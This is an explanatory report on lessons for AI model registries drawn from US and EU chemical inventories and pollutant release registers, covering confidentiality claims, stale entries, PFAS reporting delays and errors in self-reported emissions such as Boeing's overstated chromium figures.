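# Designing registries of AI systems: lessons from chemical inventories and pollutant registers

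## What chemical inventories and pollutant registers are, and why AI policy looks to them

A registry is an official list of products, activities or firms, and the firms or public bodies concerned must report to it. Governments have kept registries of chemicals since the 1970s and of industrial pollution since the 1980s. A chemical inventory lists the substances that firms make, import or sell in a country. A pollutant release register shows the public how much of each pollutant each industrial site releases or ships off as waste, usually each year. More recently, governments have begun to compile lists for artificial intelligence. Some entries describe an AI model, which is the trained program, and others describe an AI system, which is a product or service that runs on one or more models.

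The registrant is whoever files an entry and is responsible for it. Registrants mostly rely on their own measurements, estimates or judgement, a practice called self-reporting. Chemical makers and AI developers both know far more about their products than any government does, which is the main reason for comparing the two fields.

### Four kinds of record

The word "registry" covers records that do quite different jobs. The simplest kind lists what is on the market. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps such a list for chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Each entry holds little more than a name, an identifying number and some flags for legal restrictions, but listing has legal consequences. According to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*, listed substances count as "existing" and all others as "new", and a firm must notify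 the agency at least 90 days before it starts to make a new one. New York City's list of algorithmic tools does a similar job for software that city agencies use. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, trace it to a 2019 mayoral order and describe entries that gave the agency and the tool's name, start date, purpose and overall function.

A pollutant register records what factories release into the environment. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, plants in certain US industries report each year how much of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land, and how much they recycle, burn for energy or treat. AI has no established counterpart. The lists that McKernon and colleagues describe in New York, China and the European Union record what a system is and who runs it, but not the harm it does each year. A counterpart might require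 each bank to publish how many loan applicants its scoring system had wrongly refused that year. This would first require agreement on what counts as a wrongful refusal, a problem that doesn't arise when plants report pounds of benzene.

Some registries make registration a condition of sale. Under REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, a firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must send the European Chemicals Agency a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and safe handling. A firm that fails to register may not make or import the substance, according to the European Commission's *REACH in brief* (2007). *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed the same kind of rule for AI. Developers of large models would confidentially disclose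 size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and the law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model.

Finally, an incident report covers a single event. *Pollution information portals*, Orellana's (2024) report as the UN's special rapporteur on hazardous substances, gives an example from shipping. When a ship discharges more of a harmful substance than the international convention on pollution from ships permits, its master, owner or operator must tell the local maritime safety authority in a standard format. For AI, McKernon and colleagues suggest linking a registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials could match an incident to a registered model.

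### Where the chemical lists came from

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. EPA first needed a list of existing chemicals so that it could identify new ones. Manufacturers, processors and importers reported between January and May 1978 on substances that had been in commerce since January 1975. EPA published the first inventory in 1979 and a second, with about 62,000 substances, in 1982. By July 2025 it contained 86,862 substances, of which EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* lists 42,578 as active. The inventory excludes pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives because other statutes govern them.

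Europe drew a similar line between old and new chemicals, with poor results. Its inventory of "existing" chemicals listed the more than 100,000 substances that firms reported as on the market between January 1971 and September 1981. Only newer substances needed testing, at volumes as low as 10 kilograms a year. The European Commission later conceded that this had left too little information about the effects of most existing chemicals. Authorities had to assess the risks themselves, and since 1993 they had selected only 141 high-volume chemicals as priorities for assessment. The split also gave firms a reason to keep using old, untested substances, since inventing a new one meant paying for tests.

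The pollution registers have a different origin. In early December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people overnight. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the following year. Congress responded by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1986. One section of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory's yearly totals do little to prevent a sudden accident, and the act's emergency-planning provisions addressed that danger more directly. But the law also rested on the idea that people were entitled to know about the chemicals around them. Russell, a journalist who wrote about the act as it took effect, noted that it made information available on routine releases as well as accidental ones.

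The first reports, covering 1987, were due on 1 July 1988. More than 19,000 manufacturing plants submitted over 74,000 forms, one for each chemical at each plant, according to EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*. The agency published a national summary the following June. The list has since grown to 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories.

REACH came last, adopted by the EU in December 2006 and in effect from June 2007. It put old and new substances under one system and moved the work of gathering safety information from public authorities to the firms that make or import the chemicals. The Commission reasoned that industry was best placed to make sure its products did no harm.

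By then the American idea of a release register had spread abroad. The Earth Summit of 1992 urged governments to set up emission inventories, and in 1996 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended release registers to its members. A treaty on such registers, the Kyiv Protocol, followed in 2003. It came into force in 2009 and has 38 parties, according to InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties. At least 50 countries have a full register or a pilot, according to EPA's *TRI Around the World*. But Orellana found many states with no register, or with one where reporting is voluntary.

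### What a registry is for

The simplest use of a registry is to give a government the name and address of each company that registers. The company must usually also appoint someone to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or an enforcement action. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments lacked even this basic information for large AI models, because policymakers knew only what the developers had chosen to disclose. Pollution data also helps the public. Orellana describes communities that use it to identify who may be responsible for a harm and to seek a remedy.

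A registry also lets a government target its rules at specific entries. Flags in the TSCA inventory mark which substances fall under a particular order or restriction, so a firm can look up what applies to it. But a government with a list still needs staff and evidence to write such rules. The EU, for example, had more than 100,000 chemicals to consider and prioritized only 141.

Trends are harder to get. They require registrants to report the same thing, in the same units, year after year, which a release register demands and a one-off list does not. The OECD has combined figures for 14 chemicals, among them benzene and mercury, from seven registers to see whether releases were falling in line with a UN goal, a project that EPA's *TRI Around the World* describes. Even there, national registers differ in the industries, chemicals and reporting thresholds they cover, and this limits what anyone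 can conclude from adding them together. (A reporting threshold is the quantity, computing power, revenue or use above which an entry is required.)

Pollutant registers are also meant to work through publicity. The Toxics Release Inventory sets no limit on pollution, but EPA expects disclosure to give companies a strong incentive to clean up. The Kyiv Protocol rests on the same hope, that no firm will want to appear among the biggest polluters. There is evidence that people with money at stake respond to the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the stock market reacted when the data came out. A working paper, *Toxic Assets* (2012), found that median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent after fossil-fuel power plants and other industries had to start reporting in 1998. But homeowners bore that loss, and the polluters felt it only indirectly, if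 at all.

Reported releases have fallen since 1987, but whether publicity caused the drop is a separate question. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui set out to test the common belief that it did, using petroleum refineries, and observed that most existing studies were of share prices. A fall in a company's share price shows that investors noticed the disclosure, but not that the company changed its plant. The release figures also come from the companies themselves.

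An AI registry modelled on pollutant registers may create less public pressure than they do. People who live near a refinery can smell it and vote, while people refused credit by a scoring system are scattered across a country and mostly unaware of one another. A confidential registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues proposed would give up most of the pressure that comes from publicity, though it might have other benefits.

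### Chemicals as a model for AI

Leigh Dodds (2020) compared AI regulation with chemical regulation in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which he described as a thought experiment, not a worked-out proposal. He started from the REACH principle of "no data, no market", under which the firm pays to show that its substance is safe. He seems to have been most interested in a less well-known part of the law, which pushes firms that register the same substance to share test results and split the cost, so that fewer laboratory animals are used. Under US rules, a firm that pays for a test can charge later users of the data.

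Dodds asked what would happen if makers of facial recognition systems or self-driving cars had to do likewise. They would register each system with standard documentation and test it by agreed protocols. They would pool data, perhaps through a trust, so that fewer companies had to collect it again. After some years, perhaps, others could reuse the trained models, much as rival firms may eventually make a medicine. He raised several objections himself. Records about people need privacy protection that toxicity data do not. Pooling might encourage the collection of data that society would rather restrict. Some uses of AI may deserve a ban rather than registration. And the scheme would save little if few AI products needed the same data. This may well be the weakest point in the analogy, because face recognition systems differ from one firm to another in a way that benzene does not.

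Later proposals kept the registration but dropped the sharing. Hadfield and colleagues compared AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or toxins and companies that handle nuclear materials. McKernon and colleagues, who want national registries of the most capable models, cite REACH along with US registries of medical devices and radioactive sources. Hadfield is an author of both papers, so they are better read as one line of argument than as independent endorsements.

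AI systems differ greatly from chemicals. Benzene has the same structure in every factory and every year, although the TSCA inventory also includes complex reaction products and biological materials with no definite formula. A developer, however, can retrain an AI model and keep its name. Anyone who holds the files can copy the model at almost no cost, and a customer can put it to a use that the developer never considered. Chemicals can be put to new uses too, but someone still has to make and ship more of the substance, so REACH can use tonnage as a rough guide to how many people might be exposed. Software has no tonnage, so proposals for AI registries instead use the model's size or the computing power that went into training it. These measures give some indication of what a model can do, but not of how many people it affects.

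### Four questions for any registry

Anyone judging a registry, whether of chemicals or of AI systems, first has to ask how accurate its entries are. A plant that has never measured a release may estimate it with an emission factor, an average release per unit of production, and the estimate then looks like any other number in the database. A complete form can also contain unsound information. The European Commission said at the outset that a REACH registration meant only that the agency had received a dossier and had not found it incomplete. A separate and much more laborious compliance check determines whether the content meets the legal requirements.

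Registrants can ask an authority to withhold confidential business information, meaning details they regard as commercially sensitive. This can include a chemical's identity. In such cases, the public version of the TSCA inventory shows only a generic name, and EPA describes its internal master file as the only complete and accurate source. The extent of confidentiality claims depends partly on whether the law requires substantiation, meaning written reasons for keeping something secret.

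What a registry can show depends on what it counts as one entry. TSCA defines a substance by its "particular molecular identity". The Toxics Release Inventory collects one form per chemical per plant, so a reader can find the plant. An AI registry might count models, versions of models, products or companies. A single model used in thousands of products could be one entry in a registry of models but thousands of entries in a registry of products.

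The last question is what to do about firms that file falsely or never file. Goodwill alone does not seem to ensure disclosure. One submission to Orellana described multinational companies that report their pollution in countries where the law requires it and refuse to disclose similar data elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues expect most of those who comply with an AI registry to mean no harm, and they see this as an advantage because anyone who doesn't register then merits a closer look. That works only if somebody notices who is missing. They would leave this partly to customers, who could ask a developer for proof of registration before using its model.

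## The US inventory of chemicals in commerce: secrecy claims and out-of-date entries

A firm that wants to make or import a chemical in the United States can usually start at once if the TSCA inventory lists it. For any other substance, the firm must first send EPA a premanufacture notice and wait 90 days. EPA assesses the likely risks during that time and may allow production, allow it with conditions, or forbid it. When production starts, the firm files a short second notice, and EPA adds the substance to the inventory.

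The inventory therefore controls which substances can enter the market, though leniently. Once one firm has got a substance listed, others can usually make it without filing their own notice. A listing also does not certify that a substance is safe. Most of the early entries were listed because firms were already selling the substances in the 1970s, and nobody had to supply the kind of safety dossier that REACH now demands.

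Firms also have to be able to read the list, and part of it is secret. The public version lists each secret chemical under an accession number, which contains no information about the molecule, and a generic name, which must describe the structure in outline. From "substituted aromatic amine", for instance, a chemist could identify the family, but many chemicals would fit. So a firm that can't find its substance on the public list can't be sure the substance is new. It can ask EPA to check the master file, but must first show that it genuinely intends to make or import the substance. Without this requirement, rivals could uncover the secret entries by guessing them one at a time.

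### Forty years of unexamined secrecy

Before 2016, a firm that claimed secrecy rarely had to justify the claim, which never expired. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained some information that the firm claimed was confidential. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and firms withdrew nearly all of those. Firms might have withdrawn many of the other claims if challenged, although EPA presumably picked weak ones to challenge.

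Secret entries accumulated, and by 2018 EPA was concealing the identities of about 17,800 of some 85,600 listed chemicals, or about one in five, according to a court brief by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (2018). The group was suing EPA at the time, so it had reason to stress the problem.

A high number of secrecy claims doesn't prove abuse, because a new molecule's structure can be worth a lot to a competitor. But the secrecy also meant that people with no interest in trade secrets often couldn't tell whether two hazard reports on chemicals whose identities were secret were about the same chemical.

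### What Congress changed in 2016

In June 2016 Congress rewrote the secrecy rules as part of the Lautenberg Act, a broad amendment of TSCA. A firm must now claim secrecy when it files, mark exactly what it wants withheld, certify the claim and supply a copy with the secret parts removed. To keep a chemical's identity secret, it must also propose a generic name. The firm must substantiate most claims, though the act exempts a few categories, such as details of manufacturing processes and a firm's specific production volumes.

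EPA then has 90 days to review. It must rule on every claim to hide a chemical's identity once a firm has offered the chemical for sale. It must also rule on at least 25 percent of the other claims that need substantiation, which it does by taking every fourth submission that contains such a claim. The fixed interval prevents staff from picking out the easy cases.

Each decision on a secrecy claim applies only to the filing that contains the claim. For example, EPA says it might let a firm keep its name secret when the firm reports a risk from a chemical that isn't yet on sale, but refuse when the same firm reports production of a chemical it is widely known to make. If EPA refuses, it must give written reasons, and the firm can appeal to a federal district court.

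The reform also dealt with the problem of the two hazard reports. When EPA approves a claim to hide a substance's identity, it must give the substance a unique identifying number and apply that number to other filings on the same substance. Readers can then gather everything public about the chemical without learning what it is. If secrecy later ends, the number stays with the entry, according to EPA's *Unique Identifiers for Approved TSCA CBI Claims* (CBI stands for confidential business information), so readers can then trace the older filings to a named chemical. The first public inventory with these numbers appeared in September 2019, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2019), and it also gave each approved claim's expiry date. But EPA assigns a number only after it approves a claim, so slow reviews also delay the links between filings.

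Most secrecy claims now last ten years. To keep a claim longer, a firm has to request an extension and substantiate the claim again before it expires. Under the old law, a claim stayed in force if nobody did anything.

EPA did not gather the detailed procedures into a single rule until 2023. It expected the change to cost the public about $273,000 in the first year and $46,000 a year after that, which is very little for a rule that covers the whole chemical industry. Much of the rule concerns routine matters such as electronic filing and up-to-date contact details, but two of the disputes over it were substantive.

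One dispute was over health and safety studies, which TSCA gives much less confidentiality protection than other filings. EPA had to decide what counts as part of a study, and it listed details that don't, including the names of the submitting company and the laboratory. A firm can therefore ask to keep these details secret while the results become public. Some commenters wanted more exclusions, and others wanted few or none.

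The other issue concerned accession numbers, which companies use to report a chemical to EPA when its identity is secret. A customer may have to report a chemical this way without ever learning what it is. If that customer makes no secrecy claim, EPA may move the chemical to the public list, and the manufacturer loses its secret. Commenters warned that a customer could cause this by accident or on purpose. EPA replied that this had always been its position, and pointed to a 2009 update of the inventory involving 530 substances for which some manufacturers had made no claim. The position is defensible, since information that one company files openly is hard to call a secret, but it lets any one company in a supply chain end the secrecy for all of them. An AI registry that took filings from both developers and their business customers would need a rule for the same situation.

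### Sorting the active substances from the rest

The inventory had out-of-date entries as well as problems with secrecy. Once listed, a substance stayed on the inventory whether or not anyone still made it. "No one knows how many are in active commerce today," Environmental Defense Fund wrote in its brief. People nevertheless often cited the total of roughly 85,000 as the number of chemicals in use in America.

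The 2016 act required EPA to find out which listed substances were still in commerce, and a 2017 rule set out how. Manufacturers and importers had to report each listed substance they had made or imported during the ten years to June 2016. Processors could report too. EPA marked the reported substances as active and the rest as inactive. An inactive substance remains on the inventory, so a firm can bring it back into commerce without going through the review for new chemicals, but it must notify EPA first.

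When EPA published the result in February 2019, 40,655 of 86,405 substances, or 47 percent, were active. The commonly cited number of chemicals in commerce had therefore been about twice the true one. The original registrants had reported correctly in 1978, but no rule had required them to report when they stopped production.

The fix was only partial. Because of the ten-year window, a chemical last made in 2007 could qualify as active in 2019. The number of active chemicals has since risen, reaching 42,578 by July 2025. Some of that growth comes from new chemicals, but firms have little reason to report that they have dropped an old one, so the active list will probably become outdated as the original did.

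The 2017 rule also let firms that reported a hidden substance ask to keep it hidden. Environmental Defense Fund challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. It objected that EPA let a company maintain secrecy based on a claim that another company had once made, exempted chemicals made only for export, and had not properly carried out its duty to assign unique identifiers. It also argued that EPA had dropped one of the act's conditions for secrecy by not asking firms about reverse engineering, which here means buying the product and analyzing it. The act requires a firm to have a reasonable basis to believe that others can't readily discover the information that way.

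In April 2019, the court agreed with the group about reverse engineering and left the rest of the rule standing. The issue matters because if a rival with a good laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, secrecy mostly keeps the public uninformed. EPA added questions on reverse engineering when it issued its procedure for substantiating these claims in February 2020.

### The review backlog

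EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers 25,027 cases that the agency received between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 of them, approving 61 percent in full, denying 28 percent in full and approving the remaining 11 percent in part. It therefore refused about two in five decided cases at least in part. Some of these refusals may reflect poor paperwork rather than unjustified secrecy, because EPA checks the formalities before it weighs the reasons. Even so, the rate is high for claims that firms knew they might have to defend, and it makes the near-absence of review before 2016 look worse.

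The size of the backlog is less clear because EPA's figures are inconsistent. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review and 6,814 as closed without a decision, mostly because the information turned out to be exempt or no claim needed review, and in 573 cases because the firm withdrew. Together with the final decisions, these come to 34,871, almost 10,000 more than the stated total. EPA does not explain the difference, though it warns that it may need to correct its figures. If the total and the count of closed cases are right, only about 7,500 cases can still be open.

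Either number points to widespread delay. At the average rate of arrival, 90 days' worth of cases is about 700, so an agency that met its deadlines would have roughly that many open at a time. (The comparison is a little unfair, because cases arrive in bursts and some may belong to the slower review of older substances.)

That slower review, which covers the hidden identities on the active list, was due to finish in February 2024, but EPA used its power to extend the deadline by two years. During 2024 it completed an initial review for 1,395 chemicals but sent out final decisions for only 254, a shortfall it blamed on faults in its computer systems. A chemical whose claim has failed stays on the secret part of the list until the decision goes out and the time for appeal has passed, so registrants with weak claims benefit from delay.

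### The first claims expire

Confidentiality claims began to expire under the ten-year limit in June 2026. The information they protected included chemical identities and the links between particular companies and chemicals, according to *Your Expiring TSCA Confidentiality Claims* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

A firm that wants to extend a secrecy claim must ask EPA online, with fresh substantiation, at least 30 days before the claim expires. If it misses that date, EPA no longer has to protect the information and may publish it without further warning. In January 2026, EPA was still building the online form, and it promised in a notice to release nothing until firms had a chance to apply.

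EPA published its first list of expiring secrecy claims on April 24, according to its April 2026 notice. The list covered claims expiring from June 22 to July 31. A firm whose claim expired on June 22 had until May 23 to apply for an extension, about four weeks after the list came out. EPA said it would update the list monthly.

Firms could easily miss their own expiring claims. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* notes that the list gives a case number, a date and the type of submission but no company names, so each firm had to check the numbers against its own records from 2016. EPA also notifies firms directly, but these notices don't reach a company whose contact details in the relevant file are out of date, according to another law firm's alert, *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). The alert advised companies that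 had merged or reorganized to check especially carefully. Some claims may therefore lapse because an employee left years ago, even though the information is still valuable. This hurts the firm, but expiry also removes claims that nobody cares enough about to track, which human reviewers had not managed to do in forty years.

When a secrecy claim expires, EPA is free to publish the information, but its staff still have to do it. They are already behind, and each extension request adds to their work.

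### When is a smaller particle a new chemical?

TSCA's phrase "particular molecular identity" leaves out much that affects how a substance behaves. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has been on the inventory from the beginning. If a manufacturer makes it in particles smaller than 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), it has the same formula but turns transparent in sunscreen, has far more surface for its weight and may act differently in the lungs.

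In 2008 EPA took the view that a nanoscale form with the same molecular identity as a listed substance is the same substance, whatever its size or properties. Makers of the nanoscale form therefore don't need to send a premanufacture notice. But EPA told manufacturers that a carbon nanotube might well be a new chemical, because its carbon atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite and diamond.

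Environmental groups objected that firms make nanoscale materials precisely because they behave in new ways, and that new behavior is the reason for reviewing new chemicals. But the statute refers to molecular identity, not particle size. A test based on properties would also be hard to run, since a factory might create a legally new chemical each time it adjusted its mill. EPA's reading is probably the better interpretation of the law, but it is a weak way to find risks, because the least familiar forms of a substance avoid review as new chemicals when the familiar form is already listed.

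In January 2017 EPA avoided the dispute by issuing a one-time reporting rule for nanoscale materials. Firms had to report each distinct form they made, along with what they knew about its uses, exposure and hazards. The rule distinguishes forms by measured changes in particle size and in properties such as surface reactivity. The inventory kept its single entry for the substance, and EPA collected several reports under it.

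AI developers create a similar problem whenever they retrain a model or adapt it for another purpose. The model's behavior may change while its name and basic design stay the same, and a registry that lists only names would not record the change.

### Which chemicals count as PFAS

The dispute over PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) concerns a whole family of chemicals. These synthetic compounds have strong carbon-fluorine bonds, which make some of them extremely slow to break down, and some build up in the human body. In the defense budget act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered EPA to collect data on PFAS from everyone who had manufactured or imported them since 2011, but EPA had to decide which chemicals belonged to the family.

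It chose to define them by structure instead of listing them. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements for Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, a chemical falls under the rule if it contains any of three arrangements. In simplified form, these are:

- two neighboring carbon atoms, one with two fluorine atoms and the other with at least one;
- two carbon atoms with two fluorine atoms each, joined through an oxygen atom;
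- a carbon atom that carries two side groups, each made of one carbon and three fluorine atoms.

EPA's 2021 proposal contained only the first of these. The final rule, issued in October 2023, was broader but still much narrower than the OECD's 2021 definition, under which a single fully fluorinated carbon atom is usually enough to make a chemical a PFAS. Trifluoroacetic acid, a small and very persistent molecule found in rainwater, is a PFAS under the OECD's definition but not under EPA's.

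EPA counted at least 1,462 listed substances that might meet its definition, of which 770 were active. Because the definition is based on structure, a manufacturer can't escape it by making a slight variant that nobody has listed. But each registrant has to know the structure of what it handles, and the 2023 rule applied to importers of finished goods as well as to chemical companies. A firm that imported coated frying pans or waterproof jackets in 2013 had to work out what was in the coating.

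The reports were to cover uses, volumes, byproducts, health effects, worker exposure and disposal for every year from 2011 to 2022. EPA expected compliance to cost companies nearly a billion dollars (Bergeson, 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). In May 2025 a coalition of chemical companies petitioned for the exemptions in other TSCA reporting rules, such as those for impurities, byproducts, research materials and small production volumes. The coalition withdrew the petition two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *EPA Submits Proposed Rule Revising TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS to OMB* (2025) (OMB is the White House budget office).

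In November 2025 EPA still proposed every exemption the companies wanted except the one for small production volumes. The proposal would exempt imported articles, impurities, research chemicals, certain byproducts and intermediates that never leave the process, and PFAS at concentrations of 0.1 percent or less. The agency argued, in a passage quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that the law tells it to question those "likely to have relevant information".

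The point about the jacket importer is fair, since it may have only a guess to report. The concentration limit is harder to defend. A company that imported 10,000 tonnes of a mixture containing 0.1 percent PFAS could leave ten tonnes of PFAS out of its report, even if it knew the exact amount. A threshold in kilograms would have required the company to report it.

Meanwhile nobody has had to file. EPA has moved the opening date three times.

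| Decision | Reporting opens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, October 2023 | November 12, 2024 | |
| First delay, September 2024 | July 11, 2025 | Budget constraints |
| Second delay, May 2025 | April 13, 2026 | More time to develop and test the filing software |
| Third delay, April 2026 | 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, or January 31, 2027, if that is earlier | More time to review comments on the exemptions |

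The last date comes from EPA's rule of April 2026. Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, explains all three delays more simply, saying that EPA's outdated reporting site couldn't handle so many submissions. Congress provided $17 million in 2025 to update the site, less than 2 percent of what companies were expected to spend filling in the forms.

In August 2026, Senate Democrats tried to undo the third delay and lost 48 to 50. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support them. EPA had said in the spring that it planned to issue the revised rule later that year. Unless EPA moves the date again, the reporting period will open by the end of January 2027, seven years after Congress asked for the data. Firms will then be reconstructing some records from 2011.

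### Penalties

A firm that fails to report under the PFAS rule risks a civil penalty of up to $49,772 per violation per day, the maximum under TSCA as adjusted in 2025. At that rate, a single missing report could cost about $18 million after a year. TSCA also provides for criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

EPA settles most cases, and for far less than the maximum penalty. Its best-known case under TSCA's reporting duties ended in 2005, when DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million over allegations that it had withheld information for more than twenty years about the risks of PFOA, a PFAS used to make Teflon. This was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but a small sum for a company of DuPont's size. Penalties for making chemicals without the required notices tend to be smaller. In 2012 Dover Chemical agreed to pay $1.4 million over claims that it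 had done this with chlorinated paraffins, which are used in metalworking fluids and plastics.

Cases of that size are uncommon, and EPA has to discover the violation first. The inventory is little help because a company that never files leaves no entry to check. An exaggerated secrecy claim is easier to find but carries less risk for the firm. If EPA rejects the claim, the usual consequence is that the information becomes public, as it would have if the firm had never asked for secrecy.

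## The US Toxics Release Inventory: how accurate self-reported numbers are

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) consists mostly of figures for how many pounds of each chemical a plant released during the year, and the law does not require anyone to measure these amounts. Entries in the TSCA inventory can be missing or out of date, but they contain no quantities that could be inaccurate.

### Which plants report

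A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical during the year. Covered industries include manufacturing, metal and coal mining, power stations that burn coal or oil, and commercial hazardous waste treatment. EPA added natural gas processing in November 2021. It can also extend reporting to individual sites, as it did in December 2021 with 29 facilities for ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Two advocacy groups have petitioned EPA to add waste incinerators, according to its *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*.

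For most chemicals, the reporting threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a plant that makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds for a plant that uses it in another way, such as cleaning parts. Lion Technology's *From US EPA* (2024), a notice from a training company, also mentions a 100-pound threshold, which EPA applies to some chemicals that persist in the environment. All these thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A factory that cleans parts with 9,000 pounds of solvent may not have to report it, even if all of it evaporates, while a factory that processes 30,000 pounds must file even if it releases none.

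Reports for each calendar year are due by July 1 of the next year, and more than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023. The detailed form is called Form R, but some facilities may file the much simpler Form A to certify that they don't need to submit the details. In December 2006, EPA let more facilities use Form A to save them paperwork. The Government Accountability Office objected in its report *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, and Congress restored the old rules in 2009.

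Most recent changes to the TRI concern PFAS. The defense act that required the one-time collection of PFAS data under TSCA also added many of these chemicals to the TRI list and required EPA to add more every year. Borst (2026), in *EPA adds 'forever chemical' to reporting requirements*, counted 206 additions by February 2026. The latest was sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds. EPA finalized the rule adding it on February 23, but the first reporting period had begun on January 1, according to EPA's *Businesses Now Required to Track and Disclose Releases of PFHxS* (2026). The first reports are due in July 2027.

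The inventory's PFAS list has produced few reports so far. For 2023, when the list contained 189 PFAS, 61 facilities filed forms on 46 of them. Plants could leave out PFAS present only in low concentrations until EPA abolished that exemption in October 2023. EPA expected more reports from the 2024 data onward. Two years after ending the exemption, EPA proposed a similar one for its separate collection of PFAS data under TSCA.

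### How a plant arrives at its figure

A plant that already has suitable measurements must use them. Otherwise it must make "reasonable estimates", according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*. Some plants have measurements because another regulation or a company policy requires them, but many calculate their releases.

One common way to estimate a plant's releases is to multiply its production by an emission factor, which is an average release per unit of production. The estimate can be wrong for nearly every plant even if the average is accurate for the industry. Suppose that tests at a few foundries found an average release of 0.02 pounds of lead for each ton of metal poured. A foundry that pours 100,000 tons would report 2,000 pounds, even if its filters had been broken all year.

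The average is often wrong too. Most emission factors are decades old, and EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that they had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. Some factories might be releasing twice as much as the calculation predicts. EPA has since warned that many factors should "only be used as a last resort", but it still largely leaves companies to decide whether their estimates are reasonable. A factor that is too low makes every plant that uses it err in the same direction, so these errors add up in a national total, whereas random mistakes at thousands of plants would partly cancel out.

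Another method is the mass balance, in which a plant estimates its release of a chemical by subtracting the amount that left in its products and waste from the amount it bought. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered such calculations as a reference for checking release estimates. Mass balances work best when a large share of the chemical escapes. A plant that buys 100,000 pounds and ships 99,000 pounds in its products would report a release of 1,000 pounds. But if its figure for the products is off by 1 percent, the true release could be anywhere from 10 to 1,990 pounds.

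### Boeing's plant in Portland

Boeing makes metal parts for airliners at a plant on the outskirts of Portland, Oregon. It told EPA that the plant released 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The reported figure stayed near that level for two more years.

Chromium comes in several forms, and the hexavalent form causes lung cancer. Because the plant makes aircraft parts, EPA assumed that about a fifth of its chromium was hexavalent. ProPublica used EPA's data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution across the country, and the Portland plant was one of the worst hot spots on the map, with several elementary schools downwind. EPA had already published the data on its website, and nobody seemed to have complained.

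The releases had not happened. A reporter interviewed 39 people, including workers at the plant, and none had heard of a dangerous rise in emissions. An old EPA survey of chrome plating shops, including this one, had found that they released an average of about a pound a year. Boeing had told Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality that the plant released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. A fifth of the total it reported to EPA for that year would be about 390 pounds, more than 700 times as much.

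In 2016 Boeing began to count all the chromate materials it bought, but it did not subtract what stayed on the aircraft parts or what the plant's pollution controls captured, as a mass balance requires.

EPA staff had contacted the plant about some of the figures, but the plant replied that they were accurate, and EPA apparently did nothing more. This was consistent with its usual procedure, since EPA's *TRI Data Quality* leaves it to the facility to determine whether an error occurred. EPA's routine checks also concentrate on the largest changes from the previous year, so they are most likely to flag a wrong figure when it first appears, and less likely to once the plant has repeated it for a year or two.

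Oregon requires each plant to submit the calculations behind its figures, and state engineers check them. The state gave ProPublica detailed calculations, safety data sheets and the results of stack tests, which are measurements taken inside a chimney. Five air quality scientists confirmed the lower figures at ProPublica's request. Boeing then admitted that it had "actually over-reported" its emissions and said it would amend its reports.

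Boeing had given two governments very different figures for the same plant in the same year, and only the state had asked for its calculations. A reviewer who sees the worksheet can easily spot a missing subtraction, which the total alone can't reveal. Checking worksheets takes skilled staff, and EPA would have to do it for more than 21,000 facilities. But it could start with the few whose figures would mean a disaster if they were true.

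### How common are errors like this?

After the Boeing case, ProPublica tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to cause the greatest cancer risk and asked them to confirm their reports for 2014 to 2018. Companies replied for 109 facilities. They confirmed the numbers for 71 percent of these and found errors for 29 percent, or about 32. Many of the errors were trivial. Companies had typed a number in the wrong place, used the wrong method or, like Boeing, confused the amount they bought with the amount they released.

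The 29 percent cannot be applied to the whole inventory, because ProPublica chose sites that looked dangerous. Overstating releases makes a site look more dangerous, while a plant that reported a tenth of its true emissions would probably not have made the list. The 71 percent is no more reliable as a measure of accuracy, because most of the confirmations rested only on the company's word, and Boeing had also confirmed its figures to EPA.

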